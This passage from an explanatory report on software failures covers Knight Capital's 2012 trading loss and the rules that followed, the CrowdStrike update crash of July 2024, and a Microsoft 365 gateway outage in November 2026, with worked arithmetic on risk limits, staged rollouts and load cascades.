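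The technology team tried to find the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. Restoring the previous version is often a sensible first response to a bad update, since that version worked the day before, but the orders had changed. They were now arriving with the flag set to "yes", which activated Power Peg on the restored servers. The seven servers had been working correctly, but now they began to behave like the eighth. If orders were reaching all eight servers equally, this could have multiplied the number of new orders going to Power Peg by eight.

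Knight had no written procedure for when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Closing for the rest of the day would have cost the firm less than another half-minute spent looking for the fault, though disconnecting SMARS may have looked expensive because it would have interrupted service to customers. Popper put Knight's revenue for the second quarter of 2012 at $289 million, or about $4.6 million per trading day, and the firm was losing that much every 27 seconds on average.

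### Limits outside the faulty component

Most of Knight's checks for mistaken orders came before SMARS. The 212 customer orders were genuine, so they passed. SMARS then multiplied them in error and sent the resulting child orders straight to the market, with no effective check in between. One control did limit the prices of child orders to within 9.5% of the best market quote. However, it did not apply to orders that reached Knight before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, which included all 212.

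The only thing inside the router that could have stopped Power Peg was its counter, which a change to the router's code had disabled. A *hard limit*, which automatically blocks orders once they pass a set threshold, is more dependable outside the component it restrains, because a defect in that component cannot switch it off. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking two such controls. One would have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. In the 300-share example, it would have blocked the fourth child order without any information about flags or Power Peg. The other was a ceiling on the firm's total exposure that would have stopped new orders automatically.

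Knight had set a $2 million limit for the 33 Account, but nothing connected that limit to the flow of orders. The unwanted positions eventually came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. If they grew evenly, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight's final loss was about 7% of those positions, and the same rate of loss on $2 million would have been $140,000. A working cut-off would have let through somewhat more than $2 million, since orders already sent to the exchanges could still have executed.

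Hard limits sometimes stop legitimate business, which is the usual objection to them. A $2 million ceiling might well have done so on an ordinary busy day, because the account also held other positions. But even a $200 million ceiling would have stopped the orders in under a minute and a half, with a loss of perhaps $14 million. When an error grows that quickly, having an automatic limit matters far more than setting it at exactly the right level.

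After the accident, trading firms at an SEC meeting in the autumn of 2012 proposed "kill switches" that an exchange would operate, which would add a further limit outside the broker, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*.

Knight had a less expensive warning in October 2011. It ran a disaster recovery exercise with test data over a weekend, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote prices in the live market. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the controls on that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

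### The Market Access Rule

The law already required limits of this kind. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. It binds brokers who can trade directly on an exchange or a similar venue, including those who let customers use their access, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Among other things, a broker must have:

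- controls that block orders which would take a customer or the firm itself past a preset credit or capital limit;
- controls that block erroneous orders, such as duplicates and orders of an unreasonable price or size;
- a review of these controls at least once a year, and an annual certificate from the chief executive that they comply.

Most of the standards that governed the grid in 2003 carried no penalties, but Knight was subject to a binding rule. Its compliance department had concluded that the firm satisfied the rule after mostly listing existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. It had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error he did not notice.

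In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. It was the first time the SEC had enforced its market access rule. Knight had lost that much, on average, in about 70 seconds of the accident, so the penalty can have added little to what the firm had already learned. The SEC's reasoning was more useful to other brokers. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, said when the settlement was announced that firms must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm (SEC, 2013). Firms can answer those questions without first finding the defect.

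The rule still applies in 2026, and some of Knight's failings remain common. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes firms that set unreasonable limits or rely on many separate controls without considering total exposure. Others exempt certain types of order from their price checks, much as Knight did. FINRA encourages firms to test whether their hard blocks trigger. Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that FINRA also suggests firms may need to track what AI agents do and restrict their access to systems.

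### Regulation SCI

The Market Access Rule governs brokers. After Knight's loss, Mary Schapiro, then SEC chair, told her staff to speed up work on a separate rule for the systems of exchanges and other market centres (IR Impact, *New SEC testing and reporting standards expected*, 2012). The Commission adopted the rule in November 2014 as Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), which replaced a voluntary inspection programme dating from 1989.

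Regulation SCI covers organisations including exchanges, the larger alternative trading venues, and clearing agencies, which settle trades. They must have policies for keeping their systems reliable and secure, and they must correct failures and report them to the SEC. They must also test their backup plans with their members, review their systems every year and report important changes each quarter. In *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014), the SEC justifies these duties by warning that an apparently minor problem at one organisation could spread quickly through the national market.

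Regulation SCI covered only about 44 organisations when the SEC adopted it, and it left out brokers in general, according to a legal summary published by Mondaq. It would therefore not have applied to SMARS, although Knight's failure had helped to bring it about. *SEC Open Meeting on Regulation SCI*, by the industry association SIFMA, notes that two SEC commissioners, Aguilar and Stein, said at the time that more work was needed on brokers that run their own trading platforms and algorithms.

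In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the regulation to more of the market's important firms, but it formally withdrew the proposal in June 2025, according to Free Writings (2025). Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* explains that the SEC would need to issue a new proposal to pursue the change. The CFA Institute (2025), a professional body for investment managers, argued that the withdrawal of this and two other proposals had left an immediate gap in practices. The SEC's *Regulatory Flexibility Agenda* (2026), published in August, lists no new attempt to extend the regulation, though the printed version omits many of the rules the agency is working on.

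A broker like Knight must comply with the Market Access Rule, which the SEC has interpreted to cover how brokers install code as well as their trading limits. Regulation SCI does not require the broker to report changes to its systems unless it also runs a large trading venue.

### Who paid for the error

Knight wanted to cancel many of its trades, but the SEC held to its existing rules, according to *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012) by the campaign group Better Markets, citing the Wall Street Journal. Exchanges could cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" only if its price was far enough from a reference price, usually that of the last sale, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010). Whether anyone had meant to make the trade did not matter. The New York Stock Exchange identified irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades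 in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*.

Schapiro later said there had been no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes, Financial Planning reported. The people on the other side of the trades had dealt in good faith, and some had probably resold the shares already. Cancelling the trades would have moved part of the loss from the firm that caused it to people who could not have prevented it.

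Most of the cost therefore fell on Knight's shareholders. The share price dropped 32% on the day of the error and 63% the next day, about 75% in all. On 6 August a group of investors put in $400 million in exchange for stock convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares, or about $1.50 a share (Knight Capital Group, 2012). The shares had closed at $2.58 four days earlier. Knight merged with another trading firm, GETCO, the following July.

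Knight's orders also affected other investors, giving some worse prices and others better ones. According to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), Knight said the erroneous orders had not harmed its clients, although it had to send some clients to rival firms that day. Much of the $460 million presumably went to traders who sold to Knight at inflated prices or bought from it cheaply. The 2003 blackout, by contrast, mostly destroyed value, and it harmed millions of people who had no part in running the grid.

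Firms that pay for their own errors have a strong reason to limit them. Perrow's doubts concerned owners who leave part of the cost to the public. Knight's owners bore nearly all of it, yet the firm had no automatic limit on its exposure. Its managers had the right incentive but had never asked what a malfunction in SMARS could do. Schapiro said the case led other firms to ask what a similar failure would do to them, so Knight's loss may have improved controls more than the incentive had beforehand.

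Knight said that without new capital, a loss of confidence among its customers and trading partners would have threatened its ability to continue operating. If it had collapsed with billions of dollars of unwanted positions, some of the loss could have passed to those customers and partners, because a firm cannot lose more than it owns. The Market Access Rule addresses this by requiring brokers to control their risks to protect other market participants and the financial system as well as themselves.

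## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file of detection rules that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but airlines, hospitals and banks took days to recover because most of the computers had to be repaired by hand. Unlike the errors at FirstEnergy and Knight, which each began inside one company's systems, this one affected organisations all over the world at once because they had bought the same product.

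### Why security software runs in the kernel

*Endpoint security software* protects the individual computers on a network, such as laptops, servers and check-in terminals. Older antivirus programs mostly compared files with a list of known malware. Newer products, including CrowdStrike's Falcon, also monitor what programs do and block behaviour that looks like an attack. Falcon does this through a *sensor*, CrowdStrike's term for the Falcon program on each computer.

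Part of the sensor is a driver in the kernel, the core of Windows, which controls memory, hardware and every running program. Pavel Yosifovich, an expert on the design of Windows, explained to Geller (2026) why security software runs there. When a program starts, Windows can notify a kernel driver, which can stop the program before it does anything. Security software outside the kernel traditionally detected a new program only after it had started, which might be too late. Kernel code is also faster and harder for attackers to switch off. Falcon's driver loads early in start-up so it can catch malware that starts before ordinary programs.

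Because CrowdStrike's driver runs in the Windows kernel, a bad memory read in it stops the whole computer, whereas the same mistake in an ordinary application would stop only that application. The crash record CrowdStrike published from one affected computer shows a type of memory error that a driver's own error handling cannot catch.

### Twenty values for twenty-one fields

CrowdStrike releases new versions of the code for Falcon's sensor, and between releases it sends out rules that describe newly discovered signs of attack. It sends these rules in numbered *channel files*, which, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), change several times a day. A part of the sensor called the Content Interpreter compares the rules with activity on the computer.

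In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a template for rules about *named pipes*, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. Attackers also use them to control computers they have broken into. The template defined 21 fields that a rule could examine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

The mismatch did no harm at first. Each rule contains a pattern for every field, and the pattern can be a *wildcard*, which accepts any value, so the interpreter doesn't need to read the field. CrowdStrike's automated tests used 12 fixed cases whose rules all had a wildcard in field 21, so the tests never touched the missing value. A separate stress test also missed it. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), the first live rules went out on 5 March, three more updates followed in April, and all of them worked. By July, the defect had been on customers'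 computers for months without causing a failure.

On 19 July CrowdStrike added two rules against named pipes that attackers had recently begun to use. One of them had a specific pattern in field 21. The template's definition wrongly specified 21 values. Both the rules and the Content Validator, the program that checked them before release, relied on that definition, so the rules passed.

When a program next used a named pipe, the sensor tried to apply the new rule. In simplified form, the interpreter worked like this:

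```
values = list of 20 addresses, one for each piece of data

for n = 1 to 21:
    if pattern[n] is a wildcard:
        go on to the next n          # nothing to read

    if n > length(values):           # THE MISSING CHECK
        reject this rule and stop

    address = values[n]              # n = 21 reads past the end
    text = memory at address         # invalid address: crash
    if text does not match pattern[n]:
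        stop                         # the rule does not apply
```

Programmers call this an *out-of-bounds read*. In the published crash record, the list holds 20 valid addresses followed by a number that is not a valid address. Reading that number was harmless, but the driver then treated it as an address and tried to read the memory there, which caused the crash. The driver had first checked that the number was not zero, because zero often marks missing data, but any other invalid number passes that check.

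The missing two-line check would have turned the crash into a minor fault. The sensor would have rejected one rule, leaving the computer without protection against one technique, and everything else would have kept running. The check would have worked whatever the cause of the mismatch, including if the sensor had supplied 19 values or if someone had damaged the definition in some other way.

### Why every customer received the file at once

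CrowdStrike released new sensor code in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind, but it sent channel files to all customers at once. The company designed these files for responding quickly to new threats, and it considered them safer than code because they contain only data. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) describes them as collections of detection patterns with no executable code.

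That description is accurate but understates the risk. The data in a channel file determine which instructions the driver carries out, and the July file made the driver run code that no earlier file had used. Knight made a similar mistake in 2012, when a one-word setting in a customer's order started a function that had been unused for years. In both cases, the triggering change looked too small to need the precautions that the firm took, or should have taken, with new code.

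Outside checks had the same gap. CrowdStrike put every new Windows version of the sensor through Microsoft's certification programme for drivers. The tests used the channel files current on the day of certification, so they could not cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote months later. Cautious customers who kept their sensors one version behind the newest release were not protected either, because the file crashed any version from 7.11 onwards.

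### The crash loop

The file was live from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, shortly after midnight in New York and early afternoon in Sydney. Many American office computers were probably switched off and did not receive the file, but servers run all night. Computers running Linux or macOS do not use that channel file and were unaffected. The usual count of 8.5 million crashed PCs and servers comes from Microsoft, and *Microsoft's new Windows Resiliency Initiative aims to avoid another CrowdStrike incident* (Warren, 2024) repeats it. That averages about 109,000 machines for each minute the file was available.

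Withdrawing the faulty file protected computers that had not yet downloaded it, but did little for those that had, because they crashed again at each restart, usually before they could fetch the corrected version. Someone had to start each of these computers in a recovery mode that does not load the driver, then delete the file and restart. If the disk was encrypted, this usually also required a recovery key. On the first day, the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) described hospitals restoring their systems by hand.

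If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours, or more than a thousand years of full-time work for one technician. Knight's losses largely stopped growing once the firm stopped the orders and sold its shares. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update in little over an hour, but most of the loss came afterwards, because reaching all those machines took time.

By the evening of 29 July, CrowdStrike reported that the number of its Windows sensors online was back to about 99% of its level before the update. Because this figure includes the many sensors that never crashed, it can overstate how many of the affected machines had recovered. If the update had crashed one sensor in ten, for instance, a 1% shortfall overall would mean that a tenth of the affected machines were still down. The number of connected sensors also normally varies by about 1% from week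 to week, so the figure cannot show exactly when the last machines came back.

### Cancelled flights, disrupted hospitals and the cost

The US airline United cancelled more than 1,600 flights, about 12% of its schedule, and stranded more than 200,000 passengers, according to its legal complaint, described in Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). Delta, another US airline, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. It put its loss at $550 million in revenue and other costs, less $50 million it saved on fuel, according to Australian Aviation's *Delta Air Lines to face class action over CrowdStrike outage* (2025).

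| | United | Delta |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancelled flights | about 1,600 | about 7,000 |
| Loss | $114 million | $500 million after fuel savings |
| Loss per cancelled flight | about $71,000 | about $71,000 |

The close match is partly luck, because United's figure is the loss it says its insurance covers, while Delta's is its own estimate of its total loss. Still, it suggests that a cancelled flight cost the two airlines similar amounts and that Delta, which had received the same file as United, lost more because it cancelled many more flights.

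Why Delta recovered so slowly is still in dispute. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed outdated computer systems and said the airline had turned down offers of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said the airline relied more heavily on Windows than its rivals did and that CrowdStrike had offered only free consulting advice, Fortune (2024) reported. Both explanations could be true. The number of machines that crashed depended mostly on CrowdStrike, but how long the interruption lasted also depended on how each customer had set up its systems. The US Department of Transportation opened an inquiry into the delay and closed it in June 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

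In a peer-reviewed study in JAMA Network Open, researchers at the University of California San Diego examined data on 2,232 US hospitals. They found that 759, or 34%, had a detectable disruption of some service immediately after the update, Digital Health Insights reports. They counted 1,098 service outages in all, some of which affected direct patient care. The study measured whether services were working, which is easier to observe than whether patients were harmed. A hospital that loses a records system can switch to paper, with delays that may or may not matter medically.

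Estimates of the total cost are much rougher. Digital Health Insights gives a range of $5 billion to $10 billion for the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, and nearly $2 billion for healthcare. Geller puts the Fortune 500's losses at more than $5 billion. These figures leave out small businesses, public bodies and nearly every company outside the United States, so the worldwide loss was presumably larger.

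Insurance covered at most $64 million, or 56%, of United's $114 million loss. The airline had up to $200 million of cover against cyber losses but had to bear the first $50 million itself. Seven insurers paid, but United sued an eighth, Homesite, in July 2026 over a $5 million share. Homesite argues that third parties have already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

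### What a staged rollout would have changed

CrowdStrike's own analysis concluded that it should have released every set of rules in a staged rollout.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the July file to 1% of machines and watched them for an hour, the other 99% would never have received it. One percent of the 8.5 million machines that crashed is 85,000. If machines had downloaded the file at a steady rate over the 78 minutes it was available, about 65,000 of those would have crashed within the hour. The number would probably have been nearer 85,000, because machines that are online tend to download a new file soon after its release.

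| Release of the July file | Machines that crash |
|---|---:|
| To everyone at once | 8,500,000 |
| To 1%, stopped after one hour | 65,000 to 85,000 |
| To 1%, stopped after ten minutes, at a steady download rate | 11,000 |
| To one test computer at CrowdStrike | 1 |

In court, Delta has pressed the point in the last row. According to the judge's ruling, quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*, Delta alleges that testing the update on a single computer would have exposed the error. CrowdStrike's description of the defect supports this, because the file crashed a computer as soon as a program used a named pipe, which happens constantly in Windows.

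Most defects are harder to find. If a change crashes a fraction *p* of machines, the chance of seeing at least one crash in a first stage of *n* machines is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a defect that crashes one machine in a thousand, a first stage of 1,000 machines has only a 63% chance of producing a crash, and engineers might dismiss a single crash as chance. A first stage of 85,000 would produce about 85 crashes, which are harder to overlook. The first stage also has to resemble the rest of the machines, because a supplier that tries changes only on volunteers' laptops will learn little about how they affect hospital servers.

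How the supplier picks the first 1% also matters. If it picks machines at random, an airline with 10,000 computers loses about 100 of them and probably keeps flying. If it picks whole customers, the same number of machines crash, but one customer in a hundred loses all its computers and has only its own few technicians to repair them. Picking machines at random also shortens the repair, because more customers' technicians share the work.

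A staged rollout catches a latent defect only if something triggers it while the release is being monitored. The mismatch between the 20 inputs supplied and the 21 expected was already in the February sensor release, but monitoring could not have revealed it before July because nothing read field 21 until then. CrowdStrike therefore needed to stage the rules as well as the code.

### The cost of waiting

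The argument against staging is that a security update is most useful in its first hours. The July rules targeted a technique that attackers were already using, so every machine that waited for them would have stayed exposed for longer. If an update goes to 1% of machines immediately, to 10% an hour later and to all of them an hour after that, the average machine waits 1.9 hours. With several updates a day, each would be delayed by that long.

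A rough calculation shows when staging is worth the delay. At three updates a day, CrowdStrike would send about 11,000 in ten years. If one of these caused a $5 billion loss and a 1% first stage prevented 99% of it, staging would save an average of about $450,000 per update. Staging is therefore worthwhile if a 1.9-hour delay costs all the customers together less than that on average. For most updates the delay probably does cost less, since attackers would rarely succeed in those particular hours with exactly the technique that the update blocks. However, one disaster is very weak evidence of how often disasters happen, and the threshold is proportional to that frequency.

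An update against a fast-spreading worm could easily be worth more than $450,000. In such cases, a supplier can shorten the monitoring period instead of skipping it. Ten minutes would have been enough to reveal the July error, and few updates are so urgent that a ten-minute delay would greatly reduce their value. Suppliers have to trade speed against safety when a defect takes days to appear, but in July 2024 CrowdStrike could have kept nearly all the benefits of both.

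### Repairs at CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike corrected the individual mistakes within about a month. From 27 July, its build tools compared the number of fields in a template with the number of values supplied. The company added the missing bounds check to the interpreter on 25 July and planned to release it for all affected versions by 9 August, along with code that supplied the 21st value. Improved checks in the validator were due by 19 August. CrowdStrike also wrote tests that put a specific pattern in every field of every template, and hired two outside firms to review its code.

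Two other changes guard against mistakes that nobody has anticipated. New rules now go first to a small test group and then to progressively larger groups of machines, with a pause at each step to collect data. Customers can also decide where and when they receive the rules. A hospital can now update the computers in its operating theatres a few hours after those in its offices, but it must judge how much delay is safe, and it may know less about that than CrowdStrike does.

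### Moving security software out of the kernel

Staged rollouts reduce the number of machines that an error reaches. Microsoft has also worked on preventing errors in security software from stopping a machine. *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (Microsoft, 2024) describes a September 2024 meeting where the company and security vendors discussed safer ways of releasing updates. Two months later, Microsoft announced the Windows Resiliency Initiative. It said it would require vendors to release security updates gradually, and it began building a platform that would let their products work outside the kernel. A private trial of the platform was due to start in July 2025, according to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (Microsoft, 2025).

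Experts whom Geller interviewed in March 2026 saw serious drawbacks to running security software outside the kernel. It runs more slowly there and may detect an attack too late to stop it. The consultant Jeff Tang pointed out that it would also have no more power than the malware it is meant to stop, so the malware could attempt to shut it down. Criminals already use tools made for that purpose. Customers who find the new products slow might also turn off some of the protection.

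Microsoft released the platform for Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. By Microsoft's account, it addresses at least the objection about timing. Windows itself monitors files, processes and settings and notifies the security product, which can then block the activity. If a product or one of its rules causes trouble during start-up, Windows has recovery mechanisms meant to restore the system. Falcon's customers had no such safe state in 2024, when someone had to be at the keyboard to fix a bad file.

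Adoption has only begun. Microsoft's *What's next* lists the first products, from Bitdefender and Sophos, for the last quarter of 2026 and Falcon for the first quarter of 2027. CrowdStrike's technology chief, Alex Ionescu, describes the platform there as a way to "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection, which implies that some of the product will stay in the kernel. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET had predicted to Geller that products would run partly in the kernel and partly outside it.

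Moving security software out of the kernel also affects only one of the ways it can do harm. A product that can block any program has considerable power wherever it runs. A mistaken rule could block an airline's check-in software and delay passengers even while Windows ran normally, so vendors would still need to release rules in stages.

### The Delta lawsuit and who pays

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, claiming more than $500 million in losses. CrowdStrike filed its own suit the same day, blaming Delta's negligence for the number of cancellations, according to Security Management. On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed part of Delta's case to continue. Delta may try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent and that it entered Delta's computers without permission. CrowdStrike replies that its subscription agreement authorised the updates,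 according to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*.

KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reported that much of the suit had survived the ruling, while Transportation Today ran the headline *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. The judge narrowed the fraud claim, and Delta had already withdrawn two others, including one for product liability. The gross negligence claim probably matters most. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the court to reject Delta's case or limit the damages to a few million dollars, 2LT International News reports. Courts are often reluctant to let a contract limit liability for gross negligence, so proving it may be Delta's best way to avoid such a limit. Delta argues in part that CrowdStrike released the file without a staged rollout. If Delta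 wins on that point, staged rollouts could go from an engineering precaution to something close to a legal duty.

The two sides were still gathering evidence in March 2026, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in CrowdStrike's annual report. A federal court in Texas dismissed the passengers' lawsuit against the company in June 2025 and the shareholders' suit in January 2026. The passengers have appealed. *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that a federal judge let passengers revive some of their claims against Delta.

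CrowdStrike recorded about $178 million of expenses from the incident up to the end of January 2026, after insurance. That excludes the concessions it made to keep customers and any business it lost. The recorded expenses are about a third of what Delta alone says it lost, and less than 4% of the lowest estimate for the Fortune 500. CrowdStrike's customers and their insurers have so far paid for most of the damage, whereas Knight's owners paid for nearly all of Knight's error. A supplier in CrowdStrike's position therefore has a weaker financial reason to take precautions than the size of the possible damage would justify.

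## The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, servers that carry traffic for Microsoft 365, Microsoft's package of online office services, began to lock up under load. Most users of its email service, Exchange Online, could not reach their mailboxes, and the disruption lasted almost 24 hours. The defect that caused the outage had been on the servers for more than three months without causing trouble. It took effect when three ordinary conditions coincided, and the mechanism that normally protects users from failed servers then spread the failure. The authoritative account is Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026), issued on 20 November to replace a preliminary version of 15 November.

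### What a gateway server does

A large email service spreads its mailboxes over many machines, and a phone or laptop has no record of which one holds a particular mailbox. It therefore connects to a *gateway server*, which passes its request to the right machine. Any gateway server can usually handle any request, so engineers can add servers as traffic grows, or remove one for repair, without users noticing. A gateway has little authority, since it mainly forwards what others send. But a gateway problem can affect many users, because anyone whose requests can't get through has no email, even if the mailbox itself works.

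Microsoft runs two independent gateway systems that are built differently, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). This is a better precaution than FirstEnergy's backup server, which ran the same alarm program as the main one, because a defect in one gateway's software should be missing from the other. The chat and meeting service Teams and the file services SharePoint and OneDrive could use either system. Exchange Online most needed an alternative, but EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) explains that it was too large to move.

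Microsoft lists 14 affected services, including Teams, the AI assistant Copilot, and the security products Defender and Purview. Many had trouble mostly in features that rely on Exchange Online, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Teams chats and meetings kept working for most people.

### The July fix

In July 2026, Microsoft updated the Windows software on its gateway servers to correct an earlier problem, introducing a defect that could cause *lock contention*. Locks prevent race conditions like the one in FirstEnergy's alarm program, but if too many processes need the same lock, they spend their time waiting for it. On Microsoft's gateways, the waiting work used up processor capacity and memory until the servers stopped responding.

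Microsoft's load tests missed this because they ran on older machines with fewer *cores*, the parts of a processor that work in parallel. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose every request holds the lock for 10 microseconds, so the server can handle at most 100,000 requests a second, however many cores it has. If each core can take on 5,000 requests a second, a machine with 8 cores takes on at most 40,000, well below the limit. A machine with 32 cores can take on 160,000, and at that rate the queue for the lock grows until the server runs out of memory.

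The defect was in a configuration that Exchange Online used, not in standard Windows, so customers had nothing to repair on their own computers. Ordinary Windows code runs on a vast range of machines whose owners report problems, but this code ran only on Microsoft's gateways, so nobody else could run into the defect first.

Microsoft had released the update in stages over several weeks and seen no problems. Staged rollouts are particularly weak at catching this kind of defect. If a server locks up while only a few have the new code, its neighbours still run the old code and can absorb its traffic, so engineers see at most an isolated failure. A cascade becomes possible only after the update has reached most of the servers, when the rollout is nearly finished.

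### Three ordinary conditions

Microsoft's final report names three conditions that together triggered the defect:

- Planned maintenance had reduced the number of working servers. The preliminary report put the loss at nearly 14% of capacity and blamed an unrelated problem the day before.
- Teams traffic had moved from the other gateway system to the one that Exchange Online used. This happened about 15 hours before the outage.
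- North American traffic was at its peak. The outage began at 16:20 UTC, which is 11:20 in the morning in New York.

According to Microsoft, the combination was within normal operating limits and would have done no harm without the defect.

In a hypothetical system, ten gateway servers can each handle 100 requests a second, but a defect locks up any server carrying more than 85. The usual traffic is 550 requests a second, Teams adds 100, the daily peak adds 150, and maintenance removes one server.

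| Conditions present | Requests per second | Servers | Load on each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 550 | 10 | 55% |
| Maintenance | 550 | 9 | 61% |
| Teams traffic | 650 | 10 | 65% |
| Peak | 700 | 10 | 70% |
| Maintenance and Teams traffic | 650 | 9 | 72% |
| Maintenance and peak | 700 | 9 | 78% |
| Teams traffic and peak | 800 | 10 | 80% |
| All three | 800 | 9 | 89% |

Only the last row exceeds 85%, so an engineer who tested each condition alone, and then every pair, would find nothing wrong. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, because 20 conditions that can each be present or absent have more than a million combinations.

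Coincidences of this kind can also take a long time to occur. If maintenance removes servers on 10% of days and Teams traffic moves on 5%, independently of each other, both happen on one day in 200. The chance that they never fall on the same day is about 61% over 100 days, but under 3% over two years. A defect like this will probably cause no failure in its first three months, so three quiet months are little evidence of whether it will eventually cause one.

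All three conditions had much the same effect: they raised the load on each server. The headline *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) therefore makes the outage sound more like bad luck than it was. In the example, a tester who had never thought of maintenance or Teams could have found the defect by pushing one server to full load. Microsoft did run load tests, and the same test on its newest machines might have exposed the problem. It might also have missed it, because the Teams traffic changed the mix of requests as well, and the tests had not reproduced the real mix.

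### How a load cascade grows

A cascade of this kind can happen without a defect. Suppose the same ten servers are running normally at 80% load and two break down. The system shares their traffic among the other eight, which now each carry 100 requests a second, their full capacity. Any brief surge creates a queue that they can never clear. When one of them fails, the remaining seven have to carry 114% of their capacity, then six have to carry 133%, and five 160%.

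In general, if *N* servers each run at a share *u* of their capacity and *k* of them fail, the load on each of the others rises to *uN*/(*N* − *k*). The rest are overloaded once *k* exceeds *N*(1 − *u*), which here is two. Users notice slower responses before then. In the simplest model of a queue, the average response time is proportional to 1/(1 − *u*), so it nearly doubles when the load rises from 80% to 89%, and grows without limit as the load approaches 100%.

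The July defect lowered the point at which servers failed. In the example with all three conditions, nine servers are running at 89% of capacity when the defect locks one up. The load on the other eight rises to 100%, and another locks up. The remaining seven then have to carry 114%, which would overload even servers without the defect, so the defect was needed only to start the cascade.

At Microsoft, the loss of 14% of capacity would by itself have raised the load on the remaining servers by about 16%. Isolated servers began to fail in some regions after the Teams traffic arrived. Once the North American peak added to the load, more than 80% of the gateway servers stopped responding in under two hours. If all the traffic had gone to the remaining servers, each would have carried more than five times the load it would have had with every server working.

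### Automatic recovery that spreads a failure

Systems like Microsoft's constantly check whether each server is responding. When one stops, they send its traffic to the others. This works very well for everyday failures. If a disk breaks in one server out of a hundred, the other 99 each take on about 1% more work, and users notice nothing.

Moving traffic from a failed server to another works only if whatever stopped the first server will not stop the next. That is true of a broken disk but not when the traffic itself caused the failure, because the cause moves with the traffic. Microsoft's traffic management did what its designers intended, as did the computer in the chemical reactor Leveson describes. Software shifted the load on Microsoft's gateways, so engineers can change how that happens, whereas in the 2003 blackout the laws of physics shifted the load from power line to power line.

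One alternative is to refuse some requests, the equivalent of load shedding on a power grid. In the example, nine servers can safely carry 765 requests a second. Refusing 35 of the 800, or about 4%, would have kept all nine working. Those users would have had to try again later, which is a small loss compared with an outage for nearly everyone. Operators in Ohio would have had to black out whole districts for the same effect, but an email program can wait a minute and reconnect.

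Another defence is to divide the servers into separate groups, so that a failure stays in the group where it began. Microsoft had done this, with gaps between what it called "capacity units" in different regions, but a separate problem kept the gaps from stopping the cascade, as Information Age reported from the preliminary version. Without that problem, the overload might have stayed in North America. Instead, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the outage reached 74 countries, including places where it was the middle of the night.

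Automatic recovery may also have made the early warnings easier to miss. The isolated failures in the hours before the outage were a sign that something was wrong with the servers. But a few failures are routine on most days, and because the system replaces failed servers automatically, these may have looked routine too.

### Fifteen hours to a working repair

The times below for the start and end of the outage, and for when Microsoft declared it resolved, come from the final report, as given in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. All other times come from the preliminary report.

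| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 16:20 | The outage begins, and engineers receive an urgent alert |
| 19:20 | They conclude that failed servers, and not extra traffic, are causing the overload |
| 22:00 | Restarts and other early repairs have not worked |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers begin to install a correction |
| 14:17 | Webmail works normally again worldwide |
| 16:10 | The outage ends |
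| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

Unlike FirstEnergy's operators, the engineers knew within minutes that Exchange Online had a problem, but they took three hours to understand the overload. On a single server, a surge of new users looks the same as the loss of neighbouring servers, because both bring more requests. Adding servers helps with a surge, but here the new servers would have locked up too.

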